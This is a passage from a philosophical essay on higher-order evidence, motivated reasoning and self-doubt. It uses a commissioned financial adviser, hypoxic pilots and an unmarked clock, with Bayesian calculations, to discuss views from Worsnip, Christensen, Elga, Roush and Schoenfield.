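But people often can't tell what their evidence supports, so the adviser's directions are accurate but not easy to follow. Tal accepts this, and says such warnings are often a better guide to what our evidence supports than we are. Heeding them is therefore prudent. But it is also prudent to sleep well before thinking about something difficult, and staying up late doesn't by itself make anyone's beliefs irrational. Tal adds the case of Watson, who learns from psychologists that his hunches match his evidence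 slightly more often than his careful assessments do. Tal thinks it would still be irrational for Watson to believe his hunches. This is less clear than Tal suggests, because if the psychologists are right, a hunch gives Watson some information about his evidence, much as a slightly faulty gauge gives a pilot some information about her fuel.

Worsnip answers the dilemma by distinguishing two senses of "superfluous". In the first, a superfluous warning serves no useful purpose, so the adviser could ignore it. But a correct warning does serve a purpose for a fallible person, since it may be the only thing that makes her take her mistake seriously. In the second, a superfluous warning supports the same belief as the adviser's original evidence. A correct warning is superfluous in this sense, but she can safely ignore it only if she is certain that she has already responded correctly to that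 evidence. She has no right to that certainty, though an ideal reasoner might have it.

This defeats the dilemma, though Tal can still say that heeding the warning is merely prudent. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the adviser's mistake imprudence, as Tal would, or irrationality, as Worsnip would, if she ignores the warning. She has the same reason to heed it on either view, because she wants to know which of her beliefs to rely on.

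Worsnip also thinks that philosophers' examples have made the rival view look better than it is. Philosophers tend to stipulate that the believer's evidence is good and then ask whether he should lose confidence. That restricts the discussion to cases where the warning is misleading. It also encourages readers to imagine that Connor knows his evidence is good, when only the storyteller knows that.

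The rival rule, which tells people to keep only the beliefs their evidence supports, works badly when people try to follow it. Someone who sincerely holds a belief usually thinks the evidence supports it, so people who try to follow the rule will keep nearly all their beliefs. Defenders can reply that this isn't the rule's fault, because it tells people to give up unsupported beliefs even when they think the evidence supports them. They can add that a rule may be true even if it would be unwise to teach it. Worsnip's main response is that the purposes we want rules of reasoning to serve partly determine which rules are true, so we can't neatly separate whether a rule is true from whether it is wise to teach. This response depends on a controversial view about rationality.

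Worsnip suspects that some philosophers hold the rival view because it protects their other beliefs. Such a motive should make them less confident in the view only if Worsnip is right about the third premise.

White has suggested, more moderately, that discovering a suspicious cause for a belief might be a reason to go back over the arguments for it, without directly being a reason to lose confidence in it. Worsnip objects that the second examination is open to the same bias as the first. The adviser still earns the commission and still wants the fund to be good. She goes through the figures again, finds her case as strong as ever, and now also feels that she has been careful. Unless she is cautious about what the second check has shown, she will end up more confident than when she started.

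### How much confidence to lose

Suppose the adviser begins with a credence of 0.5 that the fund is the best choice. An unbiased reasoner would get the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A motivated one would conclude that the fund is best whether or not it is. Say there is a 0.3 chance that the adviser is motivated.

If the fund really is the best choice, the probability that she concludes in its favour is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93$. If it isn't, the probability is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37$. Both possibilities started out equally likely, so once she has concluded in favour of the fund, her credence should be

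$$\frac{0.93}{0.93 + 0.37} = \frac{0.93}{1.30} \approx 0.72$$

Someone with no incentive could be 0.90 confident after the same investigation. If the adviser also claims 0.90, she is overconfident, because over many such conclusions she would be right about 72 per cent of the time.

With $m$ as the chance that she is motivated, her credence after a convenient conclusion should be

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1m}{1 + m}$$

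This falls as $m$ rises, but never below 0.5, where she began. If she is certain to be motivated, she is like the person with the coin in their head, and her conclusion carries no information. So suspicion can cancel everything her reasoning added, but it doesn't make the fund less likely to be good than it was before she thought about it. People who dismiss a view by pointing out who profits from it often mistakenly treat the profit as evidence that the view is false.

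Worsnip's first premise also holds in this model. The chance that she is motivated is 0.3 before she reaches a conclusion and $0.3/0.65$, or about 0.46, after she reaches a convenient one. If she reached convenient conclusions on five unrelated questions, and was motivated about either all of them or none, the chance would rise to 0.93.

The next table repeats the calculation for three values of $m$. It also gives the credence she should have if she re-examines the question and again concludes in favour of the fund, on the generous assumption that an unbiased reasoner's errors are independent between examinations.

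| Chance that she is motivated | After a convenient conclusion | After re-examining and agreeing | After an inconvenient conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The last column gives her credence that the fund is *not* the best choice, if that is what she concludes.

Re-examination is useful to an adviser who is very probably unbiased. If the probability that she is biased is 0.3, it adds only 0.02, and at 0.6 it adds almost nothing. It therefore helps least when she is most likely to be biased and most needs the help.

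A more basic difficulty is that the adviser has to choose a row. If she thinks the chance of bias is 0.05, she can carry on much as before, but if she thinks it is 0.6, she learned little from her investigation. Her estimate of $m$ is one more audit of herself, so the regress of audits enters the calculation here. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that she will pick too low a number.

### Where the estimate can come from

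In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes people in this position as judges in their own case. His example is Amelia, another pilot at risk of hypoxia. He deliberately makes the case hard for his own view by supposing that she has done her fuel calculation perfectly. Christensen thinks she still can't be sure she has enough fuel, because under Independence she can't rely on the calculation when estimating her own reliability. The drawback is that she must give some of her evidence less weight than it would ordinarily deserve, even though that evidence settles whether she has enough fuel.

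The adviser therefore can't set $m$ at 0.05 on the grounds that the fund is excellent. She can use anything that doesn't depend on her case for the fund, such as the size of her commission or research on people in similar positions. In the experiment by Chen and Gesche, a commission made people 17 percentage points more likely to choose a product for themselves. In the model above, unbiased reasoners favour the fund half the time, and a group in which a share $m$ is motivated favours it $(1+m)/2$ of the time. A difference of 17 points would give $m = 0.34$, and the adviser's credence should then be about 0.70.

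This figure is crude because it comes from one small experiment and the model assumes that a motivated person never resists the incentive. But unlike the adviser's own guess, it does not depend on her opinion of the fund. She still has to decide whether she resembles the people in the experiment, and she can always find differences, such as her greater experience or her knowledge of her clients. Some of these may matter, but she has an incentive to overrate all of them. Under Independence, she cannot use her conclusion to support itself, but she still has some freedom in choosing what to compare herself with.

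The adviser may be quicker to find bias in other people than in herself. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has examined how people explain away disagreement by attributing bias to those who disagree, and whether they can fairly do this without also debunking themselves. Suppose a rival who charges flat fees concludes that the fund is not the best choice, and has just as much to gain from that conclusion. If both put the chance of bias at 0.3 for each side, and their errors are otherwise independent, their conclusions cancel out and both should return to 0.5. But if the adviser puts her own chance of bias at 0.05 and her rival's at 0.6, she can remain 0.81 confident that the fund is the best choice. Her rival can make the same assumptions in reverse and be 0.81 confident that it isn't. To justify her confidence, she needs independent evidence that her rival is more biased than she is. Feeling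 that this is true isn't enough, because people with a blind spot would feel that way anyway.

### Keeping the doubt within limits

If the adviser must doubt her judgement of the fund, it may seem that she should also doubt her eyesight, memory and arithmetic. She can't prove that any of these is reliable without using it or something equally open to question.

In 2018, the philosopher Katia Vavova proposed the Good Independent Reason Principle, which blocks this conclusion and which Joshi relies on in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*. It requires people to revise their confidence in a claim to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. Lacking independent proof that they are reliable is not such a reason. For the adviser, the principle draws the line where Chisholm's particularism did, between her memory of the fund's fees and her overall verdict on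 the fund. Christensen similarly holds that rationality does not require people to justify all their thinking from outside it, but does require them to respect strong positive evidence that some of it is unreliable.

This keeps the doubt from spreading to every belief, but it can still affect many. Christensen applies it to philosophy, where able people defend many detailed theories that can't all be true, so most must be false. A philosopher who is confident in seventeen controversial theories has to explain how he got so many right when his colleagues mostly fail. He could credit extraordinary luck or being much cleverer than they are. Christensen finds neither attractive, and concludes that most philosophers should be less sure of their controversial views.

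Joshi applies the principle to what he calls *creedal beliefs*, the moral, political, religious and ideological beliefs that bind a community together. He expects social rewards to distort beliefs when being wrong does the individual almost no harm, other people watch closely what the individual believes, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. Like Simler, he uses climate change as an example. Susan, who thinks it is a hoax, meets all three conditions. A bad climate policy could do her great harm, but her opinion has almost no effect on which policy her country adopts.

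If Susan thinks that Theresa May was prime minister in 2000, a friend can correct her and settle any argument with a quick search. Whether one economic policy is better than another is much harder to settle than a simple political fact like this, because there are always some arguments for the worse policy, and people can find sources that keep repeating them.

Joshi considers the objection that this test would lower our confidence in too many beliefs. A person who said that aliens built the pyramids would suffer some embarrassment, the history is hard to check personally, and a mistake about it does very little harm. Yet we shouldn't become less confident that humans built them. Joshi replies that such an error would probably reflect a wider failure of reasoning that would be harmful elsewhere, that people greet the alien theory with amusement rather than anger, and that scholars of the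 pyramids aren't under pressure to support a group's creed. The last reply is the strongest, since it explains why we can trust the scholars even if our own reasons for agreeing with them are partly social. But using it requires judging which fields are free of such pressure, and members of a group may be poor judges of the scholars who agree with them.

On Joshi's view, learning about social incentives doesn't usually take away a justification that people had before. He contrasts this with someone who reasonably believes that a red-looking piece of paper is red, and then finds out that the light in the room is red. Beliefs formed to win social rewards were never justified, according to Joshi, and learning about the psychology only helps people see this. It would follow that someone who has never heard of motivated reasoning is less aware of the problem than the adviser, but no better off.

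The adviser's own belief passes Joshi's test, at least in part, because she loses money if she is wrong about the fund. This doesn't rule out bias, since a large enough commission can outweigh that loss, and the Canadian advisers kept their expensive funds. Joshi's conditions help identify beliefs that deserve suspicion, but a belief that doesn't meet them may deserve it too.

### Conclusions against interest

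In the earlier table, the credence after an inconvenient conclusion is 0.90 in every row. If the adviser concludes that the fund is not the best choice, her credence in that conclusion should be

$$\frac{0.9(1-m)}{0.9(1-m) + 0.1(1-m)} = 0.9$$

and $m$ cancels out. A motivated reasoner in this model never reaches an unwelcome conclusion, so if she has reached one, she wasn't motivated. She can rely on her conclusion as much as an unbiased reasoner could, without estimating her own bias. No other judgement of hers has come so close to being a secure starting point.

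The result doesn't require motivated people to be completely stubborn. If they give in only when the evidence against them is overwhelming, their unwelcome conclusions would be more reliable than those of an unbiased reasoner who gives in sooner, and the adviser's credence could go above 0.90.

The 0.90 is still her estimate of how well an unbiased reasoner would do with this evidence, and she may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the commission. And if she is motivated as she is in the model, she will never reach the unwelcome conclusion, so the result can't help her.

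She also has to know which way her incentives push. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that she has the direction wrong, so that if she is motivated, her real incentive is to reject the fund. Her credence in the unwelcome conclusion should then be 0.89 if the chance that she is motivated is 0.05, 0.83 if it is 0.3, and 0.73 if it is 0.6. So this credence again depends on her estimate of her own bias.

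People can easily mistake which way their incentives point, because they usually have several at once. The adviser's commission gives her a reason to favour the fund, but she may also hope to join a flat-fee firm whose partners despise funds like it. Joshi points out that the rewards for a belief depend on the groups that matter to a person's success, and that these differ greatly between an Iranian nurse, a literary agent in New York and a Kenyan farmer. In many religious communities, unbelievers risk being shunned or worse. A young professional in New York risks little by being an atheist, and in some circles might risk more by being devout. Someone who moved from such a religious community to New York and lost their faith there might remember this as a conclusion against their own interest because it upset their parents, even though it pleased everyone whose approval they now needed.

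Unwelcome conclusions can also earn status. Joshi says that a contrarian, who rejects whatever his group believes, may hold his views for bad reasons but can't be accused of believing things because his group rewards them. That is right if he is alone, but contrarians often find each other and form a new group with its own rewards. If the adviser publicly turns against managed funds, she will lose her commission, but she may gain readers, invitations to speak and a reputation for courage. She could truthfully say that she lost a career by being honest, even if she had more to gain than to lose. If she can't tell which conclusion her incentives favor on balance, and the chance that she is motivated is 0.3, she should be 0.78 confident in whichever conclusion she reaches, welcome or unwelcome.

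## Whether one can coherently doubt one's own judgement

A colleague who knows about the adviser's commission can easily think the adviser is too confident in her fund. It is much stranger for the adviser to think this about herself. If she says "I am 0.90 confident in this fund, and 0.90 is too high", the obvious reply is that she should lower it. The calculation that took her from 0.90 to 0.72 avoided this difficulty by treating her as a fallible person whose conclusions someone could discount, but she has to do the discounting herself.

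### Believing oneself to be wrong

"It is raining, but I believe that it isn't" might well be true of someone, and it wouldn't be odd for other people to say it about him, but he can't sensibly believe it himself. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

Roy Sorensen found the same difficulty in a more general kind of self-criticism. A person is an *anti-expert* about a claim if she believes it when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. Suppose the adviser thinks she is an anti-expert about B, the claim that her fund is the best choice for most of her clients. Suppose also that she is consistent, knows exactly what she believes, and draws the simple consequences of her beliefs.

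- If she believes B, she knows that she does. An anti-expert who believes B is wrong about it, so she must conclude that B is false. She then believes both B and its opposite.
- If she doesn't believe B, she knows that too. An anti-expert who doesn't believe B has missed a truth, so she must conclude that B is true. She then believes B after all.

She therefore can't think that she is an anti-expert about B, although her colleague can think it about her without any trouble.

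Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extended this result to degrees of belief and to people who know their own beliefs well but imperfectly. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. In their example, a geologist studies the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert about geology. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, and that it is never rational for her to believe that she is one now.

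Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replied that real people can become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. This is plausible for someone who always turns the wrong way out of a railway station. He does better by admitting it and going against his instinct than by waiting for it to improve. But once he has decided to go left, he presumably believes left is correct, so he regards his first impulse as an anti-expert, not his considered opinion.

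The adviser's doubt is milder, since she doesn't think that she is usually wrong. But mild doubts run into the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone whose credence in a claim $q$ is above 0.99, and who also admits to a more than 5 per cent chance of being confidently wrong about it:

$$P\big((P(q)>0.99 \text{ and } q \text{ is false}) \text{ or } (P(q)<0.01 \text{ and } q \text{ is true})\big) > 0.05$$

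If she knows for certain that her credence in $q$ is above 0.99, she can rule out the second way of being wrong, so the chance that she is confidently wrong is just the chance that $q$ is false. If that chance is more than 0.05, her credence in $q$ must be less than 0.95, which contradicts the assumption that it is above 0.99. In general, if she knows her own credence, the chance she gives to being wrong must be one minus that credence. An adviser who knows she is 0.90 confident in her fund can give a 0.10 chance to being wrong, but not the 0.28 that seemed warranted by her commission.

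Egan and Elga advise people to revise their beliefs without ever believing that they are anti-experts. Sherrilyn Roush, who defends a rival theory, objects in her Encyclopedia entry that this leaves no reason to revise. If the geologist attributes the fault only to her past self, her present self has nothing to correct, but if she attributes it to her present self, she is incoherent. If she avoids incoherence by ignoring the evidence, she doesn't learn from it.

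The objection is weaker when the fault has passed. A doctor who has since slept can think badly of last night's diagnosis, and if she still believes it this morning, she has good reason to change it. The objection is much stronger in the adviser's case, because she is still earning the commission and so has no reason to think her judgement is any better today than when she chose the fund.

### The Self-Respect principle

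Some philosophers have thought that rationality forbids this kind of self-criticism altogether. They accept a principle known as *Self-Respect*:

$$P(q \mid P(q)=x) = x$$

Supposing that your credence in a claim is $x$, your credence in the claim should be $x$. Bas van Fraassen called this principle uncontroversial, and Robert Koons called a version of it virtually undeniable. The adviser seems to violate it because, supposing that her credence that the fund is the best is 0.90, she thinks it has only a 0.72 chance of being the best.

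Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, showed that the principle follows from coherence if people know their own credences perfectly. Suppose the adviser is certain, correctly, that her credence in B is 0.90. Conditioning on something she is already certain of changes nothing, so her credence in B, given that her credence in B is 0.90, is still 0.90.

But Christensen doesn't think that even an ideally rational person would be certain of her own credences, because anyone can make mistakes about them. Without that certainty, Self-Respect has counterexamples. Christensen doesn't believe that he is the Messiah. But suppose reputable psychologists tell him that people raised in his culture, including those who sincerely deny it, probably have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. He should take this seriously. If millions of people have that credence, nearly all of them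 are wrong, so if he has it too, his chance of being the Messiah is less than one in a million. This is less than a hundredth of what Self-Respect requires, yet it seems reasonable.

The example works because Christensen thinks he probably doesn't have the credence that he distrusts. The adviser knows very well that she is confident in her fund, so another of his examples is closer to her case. He is planning a walk in London, and his credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8. He suspects himself of optimism, and thinks that if his credence is 0.8, the real chance of sun is 0.6. He is also 0.9 sure that his credence is 0.8. To be coherent, his credence in sun would have to be

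$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times y$$

where $y$ is his credence in sun supposing that he has misjudged his own credence. Since $y$ is somewhere between 0 and 1, the total is between 0.54 and 0.64, and he can't coherently stay at 0.8. If the adviser is 0.9 sure that her credence is 0.90, and would put the chance at 0.72 on that supposition, then her credence in the fund has to be between 0.65 and 0.75.

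Christensen concludes that this has little to do with the self. If he knew that his wife also had a credence of 0.8 that it would be sunny, he would be just as incoherent to think her too optimistic while keeping his own credence at 0.8. Coherence requires people to take account of anything that, by their own standards, bears on whether a claim is true.

This result is useful to the adviser because it removes the suggestion that she should stick to her opinions just because they are hers. But it doesn't tell her what to change. She could become equally coherent by lowering her credence to 0.72 or, more comfortably, by deciding that her commission doesn't affect her and staying at 0.90.

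She might also question whether she knows her own credence. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, follows Frank Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about their dispositions. Employers who sincerely reject racism may still choose between otherwise identical CVs according to the race that the name suggests. On this view they are ignorant of what they believe, but they need not be incoherent. The adviser's investments are therefore better evidence of her credence than what she tells herself. But she has put her own savings in the fund, which agrees with what she tells herself, so uncertainty about her credence gives her little room for coherent doubt.

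### Deferring to an ideal reasoner

A person can coherently doubt her own judgement by comparing her credence with someone else's, such as that of a perfectly rational person with the same evidence. She can think "my credence is 0.90 and the ideal credence is 0.70" without contradiction, because the two credences belong to different people. She can then revise hers from 0.90 to 0.70.

Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, calls the natural version of this idea *Rational Reflection*. If $P'$ is a set of credences that might be the ideal one, then

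$$P(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal}) = P'(H)$$

for any claim $H$. If the adviser thinks the ideal credence in her fund is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.90, her own should be the average, 0.80.

But an ideal reasoner may have reason to doubt that she is ideal. Elga imagines a perfectly rational pilot, Bill. Ground control warns him that he will very probably suffer from hypoxia, which would make his credences slightly irrational. By luck his air stays normal and he remains perfectly rational, but he ought to be unsure of this until somebody tells him.

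Rational Reflection doesn't allow for Bill. Let $H$ be the claim that $P'$ is ideal. The left side of the equation is then the probability that $P'$ is ideal given that it is ideal, which is 1. The right side is how confident someone with credences $P'$ is that they are ideal, so that must also be 1. The principle therefore implies that nobody can be ideal without being certain of it.

Elga's repair is to change the right side:

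$$P(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal}) = P'(H \mid P' \text{ is ideal})$$

Suppose you don't know which of several people is the true expert, and you ask what to think if it is Sherlock. Sherlock himself may not be sure that he is the expert, so your supposition includes information he lacks. You should therefore adopt the opinions he would have if he learned that he was the expert.

The new principle also resolves a puzzle about a clock with no numbers, whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. You glance at it when it reads 12:17. Given how well you can see, you should be 99 per cent confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17, and unsure which of the three minutes it is. But if the hand is really at 12:18, you should have given some credence to 12:19, and your confidence in the original three minutes should have been about 66 per cent. So you think your confidence is probably too high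 and certainly not too low.

The clock-watcher's position looks like that of Pangloss, who is 99 per cent confident that some peace talks will succeed, while admitting that he is often too optimistic about such things and never too pessimistic. Elga argues that Pangloss is unreasonable and the clock-watcher isn't, because her overconfidence would be a sign that she is right, while his isn't a sign that the talks will succeed. If her ideal confidence is 66 per cent, the hand must be at 12:16 or 12:18, and in both cases the time is within a minute of 12:17.

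McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that the clock doesn't refute the older principle, because ideal reasoners make only random errors, not systematic ones. The adviser doesn't need to settle this dispute, since the error she fears is systematic and Pangloss, whom she resembles, fails both principles. If commission has made her too confident, her overconfidence is not evidence that the fund is good.

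She has difficulty applying either principle because both presuppose some knowledge of the ideal. To defer to a perfectly rational reader of her evidence, she needs an opinion about what that reader would conclude from the fund's fees and past returns. If she works this out from those figures herself, she will probably conclude that the ideal credence is 0.90, and would then satisfy Elga's principle without having corrected anything.

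### Letting someone else decide

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that the new principle is also too weak, because it permits people to defer to someone they know to be misleading. Suppose the adviser is undecided about whether the fund is the best. She knows that a supposed expert leans the wrong way, always giving a credence of 0.2 to the true answer and 0.8 to the false one.

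She nevertheless satisfies Elga's principle. Suppose the expert's credence that the fund is the best is 0.2. Then the fund is the best, and the adviser becomes certain of this when she learns the expert's credence. The principle compares her opinion with the one the expert would have after learning the same fact, and the expert would become certain too. Their opinions match on every such supposition, and the principle doesn't require her to match the expert's actual credence.

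Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let them make any decision for you, using their opinions instead of yours. They compare this to giving a person power of attorney, which nobody would give to an expert who always backs the losing side. They prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Their definition also allows for deference to modest experts like Bill. People can also defer on one subject only, as when they trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

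In practice, the adviser can therefore ask whether she would let a salaried analyst choose funds for her clients without knowing in advance what the analyst would choose. She can consider this without first working out the ideal credence. She needs an outside opinion from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer, and a fair estimate of that person's accuracy. Her commission can affect the estimate, since letting the analyst decide might cost her her income. But she is probably less likely to misjudge an analyst's general competence than a fund she has recommended for ten years.

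### Moving to one's record

A person who doubts her own judgement does not need an expert if she knows how often people are right when they are as confident as she is. Roush's *Second Guessing* builds a rule on this idea. It starts with a witness who saw a murder and is 0.95 confident that John did it. She then learns of research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose witnesses in her position who are 0.95 confident are right 70 per cent of the time.

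Roush writes $P$ for the witness's credences and $PR$ for objective probability, meaning how likely something really is. Her reliability is the objective probability that she is right when she has a given credence. The rule is

$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=x \text{ and } PR(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\big) = y$$

with $x = 0.95$ and $y = 0.70$ for the witness. She believes that her credence is 0.95, and that when it is 0.95 the objective probability that John is guilty is 0.70. From these it follows that the objective probability is 0.70. She then applies David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which requires people to match their credences to what they take the objective probabilities to be, and moves to 0.70. Roush calls this move recalibration.

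Roush keeps a restricted form of Self-Respect. Merely noticing that she is 0.95 confident gives the witness no reason to change her confidence, but noticing it while also knowing her track record does.

In Roush's view, a person can coherently doubt her own judgement because the laws of probability don't by themselves connect her credences to objective probabilities. A witness who is 0.95 confident in a claim while believing that its objective probability is 0.70 breaks the Principal Principle, but she isn't incoherent, so she can still learn from the news that she is overconfident. She would contradict herself, however, if she were perfectly certain and perfectly correct about her own credence.

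The escape is narrower than this suggests. If the witness accepts Roush's rule, and is 0.9 sure both that her credence is 0.95 and that her record is 0.70, her credence in John's guilt must be between 0.63 and 0.73. The same calculation raised the problem for Christensen on his London walk. She can remain at 0.95 only by breaking the rule that would resolve her doubt. Roush accepts that staying there would be a fault. The doubt is supposed to be temporary, lasting only until she moves to 0.70, and a coherent person can doubt herself in that way.

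Recalibration can also raise a credence, if someone's record shows that they are right more often than they expect. Even people who have reasoned badly can follow it. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz describe Anton and Ana, who look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Anton has read it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. If each adopts a credence of 0.6 in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz think that both should instead be 0.6 confident in Anton's conclusion, since the evidence supports it. But Ana can't act on this, because she doesn't know that she is the one who misread the evidence. The adviser doesn't know whether she is in Anton's position or Ana's, so recalibration, which either could follow, is more useful to her.

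The rule is less useful when two people with equally good records disagree. If the adviser and her flat-fee rival are each right 70 per cent of the time and reach opposite conclusions, applying the rule to both would give two incompatible claims an objective probability of 0.70 each, which is impossible. Roush concludes that they need more information. The earlier calculation, which returned both to 0.5, added some of that information by assuming that their errors were otherwise independent.

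With a good record of how her convenient conclusions turned out, the adviser wouldn't have to estimate how likely she was to be motivated, which is the hardest part of the earlier calculation. If that calculation's assumptions were correct, she would be right about 72 per cent of the time when she was 0.90 confident in such a conclusion, and she could read that figure directly from the record.

But the adviser probably doesn't have such a track record. It would have to consist of recommendations she made with about the same confidence while earning commission, and someone would have to establish which funds were the best. Her success on questions where she earned nothing would be the wrong record, however impressive. The records of other advisers on commission would be better, if she accepted that she was like them. Once she had moved her confidence to 0.72, she could also ask how reliable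 her recalibrated judgements were, which is the kind of repeated doubt that worried David Hume.

### The hypoxic pilot

Roush treats the witness much as one would treat a thermometer. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines how far this comparison can go. It works well for eyesight. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, and it looks red. If $p$ is your earlier credence and $r$ is the chance that your eyes report the colour correctly, your new credence should be

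$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$ this comes to 0.9. If you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, $r$ becomes 0.5 and the formula reduces to $p$, so you return to your starting credence, whether that was 0.5 or 0.8. Bayesians, who hold that people should revise credences by the rules of conditional probability, have no difficulty with this.

Schoenfield's main example is another pilot working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that she does, knowing that her gauges will strongly support one answer or the other. She then reasons her way to confidence that she has enough. Ground control tells her that she has probably been hypoxic and that her reasoning was no better than chance. Her reasoning was in fact perfect, but many philosophers think she should still return to 0.5.

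The standard Bayesian calculation doesn't take her there. Let $L$ be the claim that she has enough fuel and $E$ the gauge readings. Suppose that $E$ really does support $L$ to degree 0.9. An ideally rational pilot already has the right conditional credence before take-off, so $P(L \mid E) = 0.9$. At that point she also regards the future state of her brain as irrelevant to how much fuel those readings indicate. So

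$$P(L \mid E \text{ and hypoxia warning}) = 0.9$$

When she later learns both things, standard updating leaves her credence at 0.9. Before take-off, she would even expect a plan to ignore the warning to give her the most accurate credences.

The obvious remedy is to treat her reasoning like her eyesight. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that $E$ supports $L$, and otherwise thinks it supports the opposite equally strongly. Her reasoning then acts as a reading. When it comes out in favour of $L$, she becomes more confident that $E$ supports $L$. When ground control tells her that the reading is worthless, she returns to 0.5. Her credence in $L$ is then an average of what $E$ might support:

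$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

Most people wanted this result, and it follows the standard rules. But the same calculation applies when she has seen the gauges and hasn't yet done any reasoning, so her credence in $L$ should be 0.5 then too. It follows that $E$ makes it rational to be confident in either answer only when combined with her reading. If she understands this, she should be nearly certain that $E$ supports neither answer. Her credence that $E$ supports $L$ should then be close to 0, although the calculation required it to be 0.5, and she can hardly judge that $E$ supports $L$.

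Schoenfield traces the trouble to using one notion of rationality both as what the instrument is supposed to measure and as the standard for using the instrument properly. Eyesight does not raise this problem, because we use it to learn about things like walls, not about what it is rational to believe.

Schoenfield suggests a way out that changes what the pilot is uncertain about. She distinguishes a person's *instantaneous* credence, what the person would say if she had to answer at once, from her *reflective* credence, what she would think after careful reasoning. Before take-off, the pilot's instantaneous credence in $L$ given $E$ is 0.5, and her reflective credence is high. The pilot learns her reflective credence by reasoning. She normally trusts it as she would an expert, so her instantaneous credence rises. When she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting her reflective credence,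 and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. On this account, she is uncertain about a fact of her own psychology, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

The reflective credence still fails to follow the standard rule, since once the pilot is on the plane, no amount of thinking will convince her that she has enough fuel. Schoenfield compares it to a deliberately silly notion, your "paper credence", which is what you would think after reading every piece of paper within reach. If someone moves the newspaper with the weather forecast out of reach, your paper credence in rain changes even though you have learned nothing. Hypoxia similarly puts the pilot's clear-headed reasoning out of her reach.

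Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what people do when they heed such warnings, and says it no longer describes an ideally rational agent. Others may prefer to keep the ideal and accept that heeding a warning sometimes breaks the Bayesian rules.

The sketch suits the pilot better than the adviser. The pilot can compare her state in the air with her healthy state on the ground, and she has a credence of 0.5 from before the trouble began. The adviser has been earning commission for ten years, so her careful reflection may be as biased as her first reaction. If she sets aside her reasoning about this fund, she may return to an earlier credence that her commission and her firm's products had already influenced. She needs a starting credence from outside her own judgement, such as the share of comparable funds that turn out to be best for clients like hers.

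### Keeping both the belief and the doubt

She could also refuse to choose, and stay at 0.90 while accepting that her evidence doesn't support it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, by analogy with acting against one's own better judgement. Christensen adapts an example from Horowitz about Sam, a detective who works late and becomes confident that Lucy is a jewel thief. His trustworthy partner tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam remains confident that Lucy is a thief, but also becomes confident that his evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

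This seems plainly irrational, but several philosophers have defended something like it. One argument is that if Sam's evidence really does support Lucy's guilt, he ought to believe she is guilty, and misleading evidence about his own competence doesn't remove that obligation. He also ought to believe his partner. If he does both, he is akratic.

Horowitz replies by asking what an akratic person should think next. If the pilot is still sure that she has enough fuel but thinks her evidence points the other way, she has to conclude that she reached the truth by luck. She should even be grateful for the hypoxia, since without it she would have followed her evidence to a false conclusion. Similarly, the adviser would have to be grateful that her commission led her to the best fund when a fair reading of the evidence would have led her away from it, though she has no reason to believe this, even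 if she would like to.

Elga's clock-watcher shows that a slight mismatch can be reasonable. She is right to be 99 per cent confident while thinking that this is probably too high. But her case depends on a special feature of the clock that the adviser's evidence lacks.

Christensen thinks that taking such warnings seriously can require a different kind of imperfection. In a variation on his Amelia case, Amelia has a note from a reliable friend stating two facts about when some people were born. She correctly deduces a third fact from them, then notices that she is at risk of hypoxia. The risk gives her reason to be less confident in the third fact, but no reason to doubt the note. Yet being less confident in a conclusion than in the premises that entail it violates the laws of probability. Whatever she does, she breaks some requirement of ideal rationality. Christensen thinks she should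 still lower her confidence in the third fact, and that the resulting incoherence is a real but blameless flaw.

The adviser, by contrast, can keep full confidence in the fund's fees and past returns while reducing her confidence that the fund is the best choice to 0.72. This doesn't break the laws of probability, because those figures don't entail that it is the best choice.

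## Hume's endless series of corrections

The adviser lowered her credence in the fund from 0.90 to 0.72 because she put the chance that she was motivated at 0.3. But the 0.3 was her own estimate, and she can be wrong about herself as easily as about funds. If she must correct her opinion of the fund because she is fallible, it seems she must also correct the correction, and then correct that. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that anyone who reasoned like this to the end would have no beliefs left.

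### From arithmetic to nothing

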